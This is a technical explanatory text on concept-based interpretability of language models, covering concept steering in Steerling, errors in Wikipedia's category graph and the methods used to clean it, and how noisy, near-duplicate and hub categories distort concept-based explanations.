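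A strict bottleneck can be only as accurate as its concepts allow, as *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains, so many designs let extra information past it. *CLMN* (2025), for example, describes a text classifier that adds concept vectors to a language model's original features without replacing them. Steerling also has a way round its named concepts. Just before it predicts a word, it splits its internal vector *h* into three parts:

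```
h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder
```

A single multiplication turns this sum into the scores for possible next words, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word's score. A Concept Layer doesn't allow this, because the rest of the network comes after it. A user can see the score for "Economy" but has to change it and rerun the model to learn how much it affected the output.

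After a second stage of training, Steerling's named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure is a limited measure of how well people can understand the model, because it doesn't separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones, and there are three times as many unnamed concepts. The team tried removing the remainder, which would have brought the figure to 100%, but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

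Madsen and colleagues also tested pushing the model towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
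| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Editing the vectors, after first training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Editing the vectors, after second training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Editing the vectors expressed the concept more strongly than a written request did, but the text was worse. In the model from the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to training the model without edited vectors. The second stage therefore included short phases in which they edited the vectors and trained the model to respond to the edits.

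In a smaller comparison, they ran the same additional training with and without those phases. The combined score was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without, and most of the difference came from better text. The later layers in Bidusa and Markovitch's model were also trained without such phases. Adding them to that model would be harder, because someone would have to decide what it should output when "Economy" counts for less.

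## What errors does the category graph contain, and how are they removed?

Every automatic method described so far for choosing concepts follows links in the category graph. Wikipedia's editors made these links to help people browse, and a link can do that even if it puts something in a category where it doesn't belong.

### Kinds of error

Many links join subjects that are merely related. Heist and Paulheim found "Songs" under "Song awards". A song isn't an award, though someone reading about song awards may want to see songs. Piccardi, Catasta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* that "Algorithms" is under "Applied mathematics", although an algorithm isn't a kind of applied mathematics.

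Other categories, such as "Stanford University", name a single thing rather than a type of thing. Editors use this one to tag people, organizations and events connected with the university. Piccardi and colleagues blame most of the graph's problems on categories like this, whose members aren't all of one type.

Some links run the wrong way. "Capitals in Europe" was a subcategory of "London", which makes Paris and Rome part of London.

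The graph also contains cycles, where a chain of links returns to its starting point. Sarker and colleagues found "1949 establishments in Asia" both above and below "1949 establishments in India", so a program looking for the broader of the two gets a different answer depending on where it starts.

Finally, the graph contains maintenance categories, which serve only to manage pages. To remove them, Piccardi and colleagues kept only the categories below "Main topic classifications", which reduced their 2017 copy of the graph from 1.6 million categories to 1.4 million. However, *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system trained on Wikipedia's categories without such a filter, because it is often unclear which categories are only for maintenance. For example, "Lists of" categories organize a special type of article but also name a subject.

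### How one wrong link spreads

Is-a links combine into chains. If every jazz singer is a singer and every singer is a musician, then every jazz singer is a musician. A program can therefore find everything an article belongs to by following the links upward, but one wrong link makes everything above it wrong too. Heist and Paulheim give this example:

```
Electronic rock songs → Electronic rock → Rock music genres
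```

The first link is topical, since a song is not a style of music. A program that treats both links as is-a links will classify all 82 songs in the first category as genres and as members of every category above "Rock music genres".

A bad link does more damage when more lies below it. One mistake in Heist and Paulheim's CaLiGraph database placed villages in general under "Place in Myanmar", so the database classified a huge number of places as being in Myanmar, although most of them are presumably elsewhere.

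Longer chains of category links are more likely to contain an error, even if most links are correct. Suppose each link is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others. A chain of *k* links is then entirely correct with probability *qᵏ*. If *q* is 0.95, this probability is 77% for five links and 60% for ten.

### Filters based on names

CaLiGraph first filters categories by their head noun, the noun that the rest of the name describes. It keeps a category if this noun is plural, so it keeps "People from London", whose head noun is "people", and removes "London". This works because editors usually give set categories plural names and topic categories singular ones. The filter should also remove "Stanford University" and "Electronic rock". Removing "Electronic rock" would break the middle of the chain from songs to genres.

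A plural name doesn't guarantee a correct link, however. "Albums" and "Album covers" are both plural, but an album cover isn't an album. Heist and Paulheim therefore compare the head nouns at the two ends of each link as well. They keep the link if the parent's head noun is a synonym or a hypernym (a more general word) of the subcategory's:

| Subcategory | Parent | Head nouns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
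| Metallica albums | Albums by artist | albums, albums | Keep |
| Album covers | Albums | covers, albums | Cut |
| Songs | Song awards | songs, awards | Cut |
| Rappers | Singers | rappers, singers | Keep if "singer" is a known hypernym of "rapper" |

To find hypernyms, their program searches Wikipedia's articles for phrases like "singers such as rappers" and also uses an existing collection. Looser phrases can give bad results. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build databases of facts, gives a toy example in which a program learns that "voice of" often comes before a singer's name. The program then finds a sentence about "the great voice of Donald Trump" and adds him to its list of singers.

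Heist and Paulheim paid workers to check 2,000 links in the finished hierarchy, with three people voting on each. The workers judged 96.25% of them correct, give or take 0.86 percentage points. CaLiGraph now has nearly 1.3 million classes. If each has at least one link to a parent class and the error rate is the same, at least about 48,000 links are wrong.

The figure also leaves out correct links that the filters removed. For example, the program cut the link between Wikipedia's category "Births" and its parent "People" because a birth is not a kind of person. But "Births" sorts people by year of birth, so its articles are about people and the link was correct despite the misleading name. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but the filters do remove a great deal. At least 600,000 of the roughly 1.9 million subject categories that CaLiGraph started with have no class of their own.

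Comparing head nouns can't detect a reversed link between two categories with the same head noun. If an editor put "Albums" under "Metallica albums", the nouns would still match. *TiFi* (2019), which organizes the categories of fictional worlds, also compares the rest of the name. "Dwarven Realms" is "Realms" with an extra word, so "Realms" must be the broader category. This doesn't help with "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India", because each adds two words to the same phrase. Putting them in order requires some knowledge of geography. *TiFi* rejects fixed rules as too inflexible for its material and instead trains a model to combine this clue with others, such as the shape of the graph around the link.

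### Measuring what a category contains

Piccardi and colleagues wanted a clean graph to suggest section headings for unfinished articles, based on the headings common in each article's categories. Their system had to work in any language, so they cleaned the graph using each category's contents rather than English grammar.

They took the type of each article, such as person, place or event, from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They used 55 broad types and counted how many of a category's articles belonged to each. A category is pure if nearly all its articles have the same type. To measure this, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe how unequal incomes are. If *x*₁ to *x*₅₅ are the types' shares of the articles, from smallest to largest, the usual formula is

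```
G = (2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + ... + 55·x₅₅) − 56) / 55
```

Here are some invented categories with ten articles each:

| Articles | G |
|---|---|
| 10 places | 0.982 |
| 9 places, 1 person | 0.978 |
| 5 places, 5 people | 0.964 |
| 4 people, 3 organizations, 3 events | 0.949 |

Piccardi and colleagues removed the 5.7% of categories that scored below 0.966. By the usual formula, a category with only two types of article passes if the larger type makes up at least 57% of it. This test is lenient, since a category of 60 singers and 40 songs would pass.

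They chose this threshold using 710 human judgements. Each person saw an article and the name of a category somewhere above it in the graph, and answered "Is this a C?", with the category's name in place of C. At 0.966, precision and recall were both 0.71, meaning that 71% of the article and category pairs that remained in the graph were correct, and 71% of the correct pairs remained. Because they used the same judgements to choose the threshold and to calculate these figures, precision and recall could be slightly lower for new pairs.

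CaLiGraph's much higher figure of 96.25% is for single links, whereas the pairs in this test could be many links apart. If each link in a chain of nine had a 96.25% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only 71% of the time. The two methods may therefore be closer in quality than they appear.

The purity test can miss a misplaced subcategory that is much larger than its parent. The program works from the bottom of the graph up. When a category passes the test, the program adds its articles to its parent's before scoring the parent. Suppose "Song awards" contains 100 articles about awards and inherits 9,900 from its misplaced subcategory "Songs". Now 99% of its articles are about songs, so "Song awards" has a purity of 0.981 and passes easily, and every song counts as a song award.

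The method also misses wrong links between things of the same type. For example, it would miss the link from villages to "Place in Myanmar", because both ends contain only places.

### Comparing a category with its siblings

Simhi and Markovitch rank subcategories by a siblings score, which assumes that subcategories joined to a parent by is-a links should be similar to one another, and that similar categories tend to share other parents. The score does not use grammar or an outside database.

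For a category *c* and one of its parents *p*, the siblings are the other subcategories of *p*. The score is

```
score(p, c) = average over siblings s of  |parents(c) ∩ parents(s)| / |parents(c)|
```

For each sibling, this gives the share of *c*'s parents that the sibling also has.

In an invented example, "Songs" has three parents, "Musical compositions", "Vocal music" and "Song awards". These are the other categories below them:

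| Category | Its parents | Shared with "Songs" |
|---|---|---|
| Operas | Musical compositions, Vocal music, Theatre | 2 of 3 |
| Cantatas | Musical compositions, Vocal music | 2 of 3 |
| Symphonies | Musical compositions, Orchestral music | 1 of 3 |
| Songwriting awards | Song awards, Music awards | 1 of 3 |
| Film awards for Best Song | Song awards, Film awards | 1 of 3 |

The siblings under "Vocal music" are operas and cantatas, so that link scores 0.67. The siblings under "Musical compositions" also include symphonies, which lowers the average to 0.56. The two siblings under "Song awards" have nothing else in common with songs, so that link scores 0.33.

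Simhi and Markovitch then remove the lowest-scoring 35% of each category's parent links. For "Songs", they remove one of three links, the one to "Song awards".

This rule is weak because it removes the same share of links whether or not they are wrong. "Songs" would have lost one of its three parents even if all three had been correct, and "Fish" would lose about 40 of its 114. The score also can't show that a category's only parent is wrong, because every sibling shares that parent and the link therefore always scores 1.

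Consistent mistakes are also hard to find with this score. If editors had put "Operas" and "Cantatas" under "Song awards" as well, the three categories would have had more parents in common, and the wrong links would have scored higher. Simhi and Markovitch don't report how many of the links they removed were wrong, so the score has no evaluation comparable to CaLiGraph's 2,000 checked links.

### Two ways to break cycles

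To remove cycles, Piccardi and colleagues used a standard heuristic that looks for a small set of links whose removal leaves the graph without cycles. They removed 4,011 of the 3.9 million links, or about 0.1%. Cycles are rare by this measure, but a single one can send a program that doesn't check for them into an endless loop.

The heuristic keeps the number of removed links low, but the links it removes aren't necessarily the incorrect ones. For example, the categories for 1949 establishments in Asia and in India each contain the other. Removing either link breaks the cycle, so half the time the heuristic might keep the wrong one and leave the Asia category inside the India category.

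Piccardi and colleagues also tried ranking categories by how central they are in the graph, then removing every link whose parent is less central than its subcategory. This removes all cycles, because every remaining link goes from a higher-ranked category to a lower-ranked one. But central categories aren't always broad. The ranking put monkeys below Catarrhini, which Piccardi and colleagues describe as a class of monkeys, so they abandoned the method.

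Sarker and colleagues' program works down the graph from the root one level at a time, discarding any link that leads back to a category above. If "1949 establishments in Asia" is six links from the root and "1949 establishments in India" is seven, the program reaches Asia first and keeps the link down to India. When it later finds a link from India down to Asia, it discards that link.

This will often be right, since broad categories tend to be near the root. It goes wrong when a narrow category has an unusually short path to the root. If a stray link put the category for India five links from the root, the program would keep the wrong link and discard the right one.

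#### What else disappeared from the Wikipedia Knowledge Graph

Sarker and colleagues published their graph, with and without cycles, as the Wikipedia Knowledge Graph. Each article becomes an individual, each category becomes a class, and the links become statements that an individual belongs to a class or that one class is a subclass of another. They first tried collecting the categories page by page from the live site, which took about five days, whereas using a Wikipedia dump took an hour.

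They conclude that breaking the cycles loses very little information. Their own counts don't support this:

| | With cycles | Without cycles | Loss | Loss as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| Articles | 6,145,050 | 6,079,748 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Subclass links | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33.4% | Not given |
| Class memberships | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51.2% | 0.5% |

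The version without cycles has lost a third of its subclass links and more than half of its class memberships. The paper prints these fractions as if they were percentages, so a loss of about half appears as half a percent.

Breaking cycles can't explain the lost memberships, because it never requires removing an article from a category. An article has nothing below it, so it can't be part of a cycle.

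The appendix suggests another explanation. The program it describes records every category an article belongs to, except administrative pages. Its check for those pages probably misses tracking categories such as "Articles with short description", because Wikipedia stores them as ordinary categories. The version of the graph without cycles comes from a search down from "Main topic classifications", which would reach a tracking category only if a subject category linked to it.

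The numbers fit this explanation. If the 41,366 missing categories account for all of the missing memberships, they averaged 709 articles each, compared with 15 for the remaining categories. Tracking categories are often enormous, so they could easily produce such an average. If so, losing most of these memberships probably doesn't matter to anyone interested in articles' subjects.

The missing subclass links are harder to explain. Tracking categories can contain other categories as well as articles, so some of the links were probably removed with them. The search may also discard links that aren't part of a cycle. A link from a level-six category back to a level-four category closes a cycle only if a chain of links also leads from the level-four category down to the level-six one, and Sarker and colleagues don't say whether their program checks for this. Piccardi and colleagues needed to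 remove only one link in a thousand to break the cycles, so cycles alone are very unlikely to explain the loss of a third of the subclass links.

Sarker and colleagues tested for lost information, but their test was very unlikely to detect any. They took the 22 categories whose names exactly match a concept in both DBpedia and SUMO, a hand-built ontology, and checked whether the parents were similar in meaning. They didn't compare these parents with those in the version of their own graph that has cycles. Matching by name also paired different concepts. For example, the parents of "Sound" are "Consciousness" and "Mind" in the Wikipedia graph, but in SUMO a sound is a body of water.

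Anyone using this graph for CES should also check the category names. Sarker and colleagues replaced spaces and most punctuation in article titles with underscores. If they did the same to category names, "Guns N' Roses albums" has lost its apostrophe, and the model should receive the original name.

### Wikidata and language models

YAGO, a large database of facts, took the more drastic approach of dropping Wikipedia's categories in version 4. Up to version 3, it combined them with WordNet and had 819,292 classes. It now takes its classes from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit directly, and from Schema.org, a small vocabulary for describing web pages. YAGO's developers linked the two by hand, so the top of the hierarchy is clean, but the lower levels come from Wikidata unchanged.

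Wikidata has an explicit "subclass of" relation, so its editors do at least mean to state is-a links. They still make the same sorts of mistakes. Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024), in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, found that a city was a mathematical object:

```
city → spatial entity → geometric object → mathematical object
```

They also found cycles and duplicates, such as separate classes for "human" and "person". They gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, the names and descriptions of the two classes that each link joined, and asked whether the lower class was a subclass of the upper one, a superclass of it, equivalent to it, irrelevant to it, or none of these. A program then used the answers to cut links, merge classes and remove rare ones.

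The result, WiKC, has 17,000 classes, down from 4.1 million in Wikidata. Most of this reduction came from simple rules, such as removing classes without members or descriptions, which cut the number to about 40,000 before the language model checked any links.

Mixtral made some odd mistakes. For a link between "coke plant" and "coke", it invented a new class for the plant's product. In another case, it correctly explained that an input device is a type of physical interface, then gave the opposite answer. WiKC did better than Wikidata in a test of whether classes fit particular things, such as whether "city or town" fits Paris. However, Mixtral was also the judge in that test, so any misunderstanding that affected the cleaning could also have affected the test results.

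Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) improved the procedure in *WiCleanData*. They ask two yes-or-no questions about each link, one for each direction:

| Is A a subclass of B? | Is B a subclass of A? | Conclusion about the link from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Correct |
| Yes | Yes | The classes are equivalent |
| No | Yes | Reversed |
| No | No | Irrelevant |

Three models from different companies answer both questions, and the majority answer is used, which reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Descriptions also help to identify wrong links. For example, Wikidata listed "video work" under "video recording", which its description defines as the technique of recording. Through this link, films were classified as a kind of condition. The models labelled the link irrelevant, and the program removed it.

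WiCleanData has 35,000 classes, and the average number of paths from a class to the root fell from 75 to 5. It still contains errors that can't be found by checking links one at a time. For example, it classes a book as a communications medium, and each link above that may look acceptable, but together they make a book a kind of state. The obvious remedy is to also ask the models about pairs of classes several links apart, as Piccardi and colleagues asked people, but Peng and colleagues don't do this. They also don't report any human check of the links.

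Language models can also add categories. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that generates new classes and has a model score how relevant each is to its parent. The tool keeps a class if its score is at least the average similarity in the existing hierarchy. If many categories in the hierarchy were only loosely related to their parents, that average would be low, and the tool would also accept loosely related classes.

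The same two-question check could be run on Wikipedia's categories. With three models, the 3.9 million links in Piccardi and colleagues' graph would need about 23 million short answers, a large but feasible number. But category names might give the models too little information, because many would lack the descriptions that helped with "video recording".

### Which errors matter for CES

Once someone has chosen a concept set, CES uses only the concepts' names, so wrong links, reversed links and cycles do not affect the scores. For example, the similarity between a sentence and "Songs" is the same whether or not "Songs" is under "Song awards". However, any maintenance categories left in the set can still match a text.

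Choosing the set, by contrast, depends on the hierarchy. A wrong link can reduce a category's depth, or distance from the root, but never increase it. Suppose "London" is at depth 4 and the correct path from the root to "Capitals in Europe" has six links. The reversed link from "London" moves "Capitals in Europe" up to depth 5, and the categories below it may move up too. Removing links can increase a category's depth or cut it off from the root.

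Selective refinement depends on the links below the concepts it expands, so expanding "Song awards" could add "Songs" to the set through a wrong link. Cycles are mostly harmless, since adding a category that is already in the set changes nothing. But if the user chooses to drop each parent after expanding it, two categories in a cycle could keep replacing each other, and the set might never reach the desired size.

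Methods that follow links upward from an article or object need much more accurate links, because they apply every category they reach to that article or object. Some programs that label neurons in image models work this way.

CES doesn't need every link to be an is-a link, and a filter that enforces this can remove useful categories and links. The plural rule would remove "Health", "Opera" and "Machine learning", which are all good descriptions of a text. Placing "Algorithms" under "Applied mathematics" is an error in a hierarchy of types, but a text about algorithms is usually related to applied mathematics.

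For explaining texts, it would be more suitable to judge each link by whether a text about the subcategory is normally also about the parent. "Algorithms" under "Applied mathematics" would pass this test, and so would "German inventors" under "Science and technology in Germany", a link that Sarker and colleagues consider odd. "Capitals in Europe" under "London" would fail, as would "Songs" under "Song awards", since most songs never win an award.

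## How do noisy and overlapping categories distort an explanation?

Bidusa and Markovitch list the 100 categories that their variance-guided search chose for each of three text collections, and they judge the noise in these lists to be minimal. Many of the categories are sensible, such as "Electoral fraud" for the news stories in AG News and "Pubs" for the Yelp reviews. But the AG News list also contains "Sports venue logos" and both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", and the Yelp list contains "Potato museums" and "Toy halls of fame". Two of the three lists include the root of the graph.

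Whether this is minimal depends on what one counts as noise. The table counts only names that would make poor or redundant explanations for almost any text:

| Collection | Names that sort a subject, such as "Dairy by country" | The root, images and lists | Plurals of another name on the list | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Yelp | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| DBpedia | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

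Each name counts once, so "Sport by year" and "Sports by year" are both in the first column. The plurals are names like "Dances", which is on the Yelp list along with "Dance". The total is 35 of 300, or about 12%.

A stricter count would add categories that are good concepts but have little to do with the texts. The Yelp list includes "Antarctica", "Veto" and "Germanic religion". It has eight categories about dance but lacks "Restaurants". It also shares 23 of its 100 entries with the DBpedia list, including "Veto" and "Ancient artists", although restaurant reviews have little in common with descriptions of animals and films. A category like "Veto" may still help a classifier, for example if complaints are slightly closer to it than praise is, but it would confuse a person who saw it in the explanation of a restaurant review.

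The concept lists also cover topics unevenly. AG News has four equally common classes, but about 41 of its concepts concern sport (including "Chess patrons" and "Kite festivals") and only eight concern business.

### Near-duplicates in a short list

An explanation usually shows three or five categories, so each near-duplicate takes the place of a category that could describe another aspect of the text. For example, a news story about a bankrupt football club might score 0.55 for "Sports team seasons", 0.54 for "Sports administration", 0.53 for "Sports" and 0.52 for "Business". A list of three would include only sports categories, although the model places the story almost as close to business.

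Simhi and Markovitch ranked all the depth-3 categories for the sentence "The search for life on Mars and ocean worlds in our solar system". The top five were "Extraterrestrial life", "Mesozoic life", "Paleozoic life", "Explorers" and "Polar exploration". "Discoveries by astronomer" is also at depth 3 and ranked third in the concept set tailored to the article. Its score was the same in both rankings, since the model and the sentence were the same, but it wasn't in the top five here because the larger set included categories about life in two prehistoric eras and about polar exploration that scored higher.

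A tailored set can also be crowded with similar categories. For the sentence about a contagious virus, the fourth and fifth categories in such a set were "COVID-19 pandemic in Europe" and "COVID-19 pandemic in Asia", although the sentence mentions neither continent.

Crowding also complicates the comparison between models. ST5 placed the phrase "New York" almost as close to "Manhattan Project" as "nuclear bomb", but its three closest categories were all nuclear, which makes New York seem absent from its representation. A category about New York might have ranked close behind those three.

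One remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the concept set in advance. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) do this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. They used common words and phrases from captions as concepts, and removed some until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9. This would probably remove either "Sport by year" or "Sports by year". A gentler alternative is to keep every category in the set but skip any that is too close to one already in the explanation. A text about fossils could then still match "Mesozoic life".

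### Dropping parents

Selective refinement can leave a parent category and its child in the same list. When Simhi and Markovitch dropped the parents, the random forests' agreement hardly changed, but this doesn't show whether the lists are easier to read with or without them.

If "Viruses" and "Virus taxonomy" carry the same information, a forest can use either one without losing anything. But if an explanation shows a reader only three names and includes both of these, one of the three is redundant.

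Removing a parent category after expanding it into its subcategories may remove the better name. "Viruses" ranked first and "Virus taxonomy" third in the tailored list for the virus sentence. If the algorithm reached "Virus taxonomy" by expanding "Viruses", dropping parents would delete the plain description and keep the technical one. Simhi and Markovitch observed that keeping the parent often improves the interpretation, and they keep it by default. Dropping parents also doesn't help with overlapping siblings, such as the two categories for the pandemic in Europe and in Asia.

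A better test would use texts with two known subjects, like the story about the bankrupt football club. Readers would see a list made with or without parent categories and try to name the subjects. The better method would be the one that helped readers name both subjects more often.

### Shortcuts that change the candidates

Some very narrow categories are near the top of the graph. "Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic" is at depth 2 in Simhi and Markovitch's graph, while "COVID-19 pandemic in Europe" is at depth 5. Presumably an editor put the first one directly below a broad category for organizations. That link may be a correct is-a link, but it skips the intermediate levels. When CES ranks the 706 categories at depth 2 for the virus sentence, the organizations category comes first, ahead of "Global health" and "Health disasters", although the sentence has nothing to do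 with organizations.

A shortcut can also remove a good category from an explanation. "Infectious diseases" is at depth 3, where it ranks second for the virus sentence. If an editor also listed it directly under "Health", it would move to depth 2 and drop out of the depth-3 set, changing the explanation even though the model stayed the same.

When a method searches down the category graph, one link can admit or exclude a whole branch. "Potato museums" probably reached the Yelp list through "Food and drink" and then "Food and drink museums". A filter that compares head nouns would cut the link between those two categories, because a museum isn't a kind of food. The search could then find "Potato museums" only by another route. "Restaurants" may be missing because the search stopped at its parent category.

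### Categories that are close to everything

Some vectors, called hubs, are close to a great many others. A category whose vector is a hub would appear in the explanations of many unrelated texts. "Mass media", which ranks first among the depth-1 categories for the virus sentence, may be such a category.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested several sentence models, including Simhi and Markovitch's main one, for hubs, which are texts that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. They found every text's ten nearest neighbours and counted how often each text appeared as a neighbour, which is ten times on average. A few texts with very high counts make the skewness high, while a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. For Simhi and Markovitch's model, the skewness was 1.93 on AG News, 2.08 on a sample from Yahoo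 and 6.61 on 20 Newsgroups.

The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The 20 Newsgroups data include 268 posts that are empty or contain only spaces. These presumably have identical vectors, so a program would tend to return the same ten of them as the nearest neighbours of all the other empty posts. Those ten would look like hubs even if no real post were near them. In one of the models Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, ten of the empty posts had counts above 100 and 252 had zero.

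Still, reducing hubs helped. Nielsen and Hansen reshaped the values in each dimension to follow a bell curve, then replaced the distance between two texts with the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour. On 20 Newsgroups, the skewness for Simhi and Markovitch's model fell to 2.05, and a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate fell from 32.2% to 29.6%. Some of the gain may have come from other effects of the reshaping.

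Recent work on search finds the same problem. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that hubs become more dominant as the number of dimensions grows. *HypRAG* (2026) describes a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries, each returning ten results. With one method of producing a single vector per passage, 97.45% of the passages appeared in no results. The results had room for 69,800 different passages, but only about 2,550 appeared.

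These experiments measured hubs among texts, not category names. To check CES for hubs, one could explain 10,000 varied texts and count how often each category reaches the top three. If all 768 categories came up equally often, each would appear about 39 times, so one that appeared 2,000 times would be suspicious.

A simple correction is to compare each score with the category's usual score. Here are some invented numbers for the virus sentence:

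| Category | Score | Average over many texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Health | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

"Mass media" has the higher score, but the score for "Health" is much higher than usual, so "Health" would come first after the correction. The corrected list has a slightly different meaning, though, because it describes how the text differs from the others. If every text in the comparison came from a newspaper, the corrected list would not show that the model represents them all as news.

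A hub isn't always a mistake. In a collection of political news, for example, "Politics" should appear often. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have focused on removing hubs and paid little attention to whether they are always harmful.

### The same score in different models

Cosine similarity works badly when a few directions contain most of the variation between vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. In ten of the models, the vectors were well spread out, and no other measure was noticeably better than cosine. In the other nine, the best alternative raised the correlation with the correct answers by 0.055 on average.

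GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of the variance in a single coordinate and an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences. This is a serious problem for Simhi and Markovitch's attempt to follow the word "Government" through the layers of GPT-2 and BERT, another of the nine crowded models. If category names are as tightly packed as sentences, a change in the third decimal place of a category's similarity could raise it hundreds of places in the ranking.

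Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average correlation for cosine in the crowded models from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine. The "Government" experiment is worth repeating with the dominant directions removed. The small sentence model that Bidusa and Markovitch used is among the well-spread models, so their scores should be less affected.

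Even among models designed for comparing sentences, the same cosine score can mean different things in different models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six such models' scores with people's ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating between 0.70 and 0.76 in three models, including Bidusa and Markovitch's, but only 0.19 in e5-base. All six models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did.

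With e5-base, 82.6% of the test pairs scored at least 0.8, so a near-duplicate cutoff that removes only synonyms in one model could remove many distinct concepts in another.

For each model, Tacheny fits an increasing function that converts a cosine into the rating people would be expected to give. This could help someone decide whether 0.48 is a high score, but it can't change the order of a list, so hubs and near-duplicates would keep their places. Tacheny fitted the function to ratings of how similar two sentences were, and it gave values that were too low for two data sets in which people had rated how related the sentences were. A text and its category are usually related rather than similar in meaning, so CES would need ratings of texts paired with categories.

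### Why a score is not a share of the meaning

A score of 0.48 for "Schools" does not mean that 48% of the text is about schools. The same toy sentence about flu scored 0.96 for "Infectious diseases", and the two scores add up to 1.44. Adding a near-duplicate of "Infectious diseases" to the categories would raise the sum to about 2.4 without changing the text.

The scores overlap because the concept vectors do. "Infectious diseases" and "Schools" have a cosine similarity of 0.36, so any text close to the first also scores somewhat on the second. If all the concept vectors were at right angles and spanned the space, the squares of a text's scores would add up to 1, and one could reasonably call each square a share of the text's vector.

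A decomposition removes the overlap by asking how much of each concept one needs to build the text's vector. For the toy sentence, the exact answer is

```
0.75 × Infectious diseases + 0.58 × Schools − 0.47 × Volcanoes
```

This is correct arithmetic but a bad explanation, because the sentence's similarity to "Volcanoes" was 0. The negative weight only cancels a part of the "Schools" vector that the sentence doesn't share. Bhalla and colleagues therefore allow only positive weights. With that restriction, the closest match is 0.90 × "Infectious diseases" + 0.15 × "Schools". Most of the original 0.48 for "Schools" came from its overlap with "Infectious diseases".

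SpLiCE also requires the decomposition to be sparse, meaning that it uses few concepts. Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 for each image, chosen from 15,000. Sparsity keeps several names for one subject from all receiving credit. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes that problem in models for images and text, where synonyms in the vocabulary raise the scores and make too many concepts seem present. Its method trains a small network to lower the scores of irrelevant concepts, and also favours sparse weights.

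Decomposition assumes that a text's vector is roughly the sum of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by joining two captions and comparing the joined caption's vector with the vectors of the separate captions. The best combination, about 0.59 of the first plus 0.47 of the second, had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the joined caption's vector. This is good support for the assumption in CLIP, but captions are simple and a sentence model may behave differently.

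Sparse methods are unstable when concepts are near-duplicates. If two concepts fit a text almost equally well, a tiny change in the text can change which one the method selects. This is harmless for "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", but listing only one of "COVID-19 pandemic in Europe" and "COVID-19 pandemic in Asia" would suggest a location that the text never mentions.

Another option is to make the concepts orthogonal by subtracting from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. The scores would no longer overlap, but the category names would no longer describe the dimensions accurately. After "Sports", for example, the next dimension might be "Sports journalism, minus its similarity to sports". The dimensions would also depend on the order, so starting with journalism would give different ones.

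### Editing one of two near-duplicates

In a Concept Layer, the model rebuilds its vector from the category scores, so overlap can affect the output as well as the explanation. For example, if a text has the vector (1, 0) and two concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31), the cosine similarity between the concepts is 0.95 and the text scores 1 and 0.95 on them. If nobody edits the scores, the layer rebuilds (1, 0) exactly.

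Now suppose someone halves the first score. The layer must find a vector (x, y) that fits both scores:

```
x                = 0.5
0.95x + 0.3122y  = 0.95
```

The solution is about (0.5, 1.52), which is 1.6 times as long as the original vector and points about 72 degrees away from it. The edited scores describe a text that is half as close to the first concept as before but just as close to the second. Since the concepts are almost the same, the layer can match both scores only by moving the vector a long way in the one direction that distinguishes them.

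The effect grows quickly as the concepts get closer:

| Cosine between the concepts | Rebuilt vector after halving the first score | Its length | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.29) | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | (0.5, 0.67) | 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.95 | (0.5, 1.52) | 1.60 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | (0.5, 3.51) | 3.54 | 14.1 |

Mathematicians call a calculation like this ill-conditioned because small changes in the input can cause large changes in the result. The condition number measures how large this effect can be. With a condition number of 6.2, changing the scores by 1% can change the rebuilt vector by up to 6.2%. For two concepts with cosine *r*, the condition number is the square root of (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

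An exact duplicate does less damage than a near-duplicate. If both concepts had the vector (1, 0), no vector could score 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. The pseudo-inverse would return the compromise (0.75, 0), which weakens the edit but keeps its direction.

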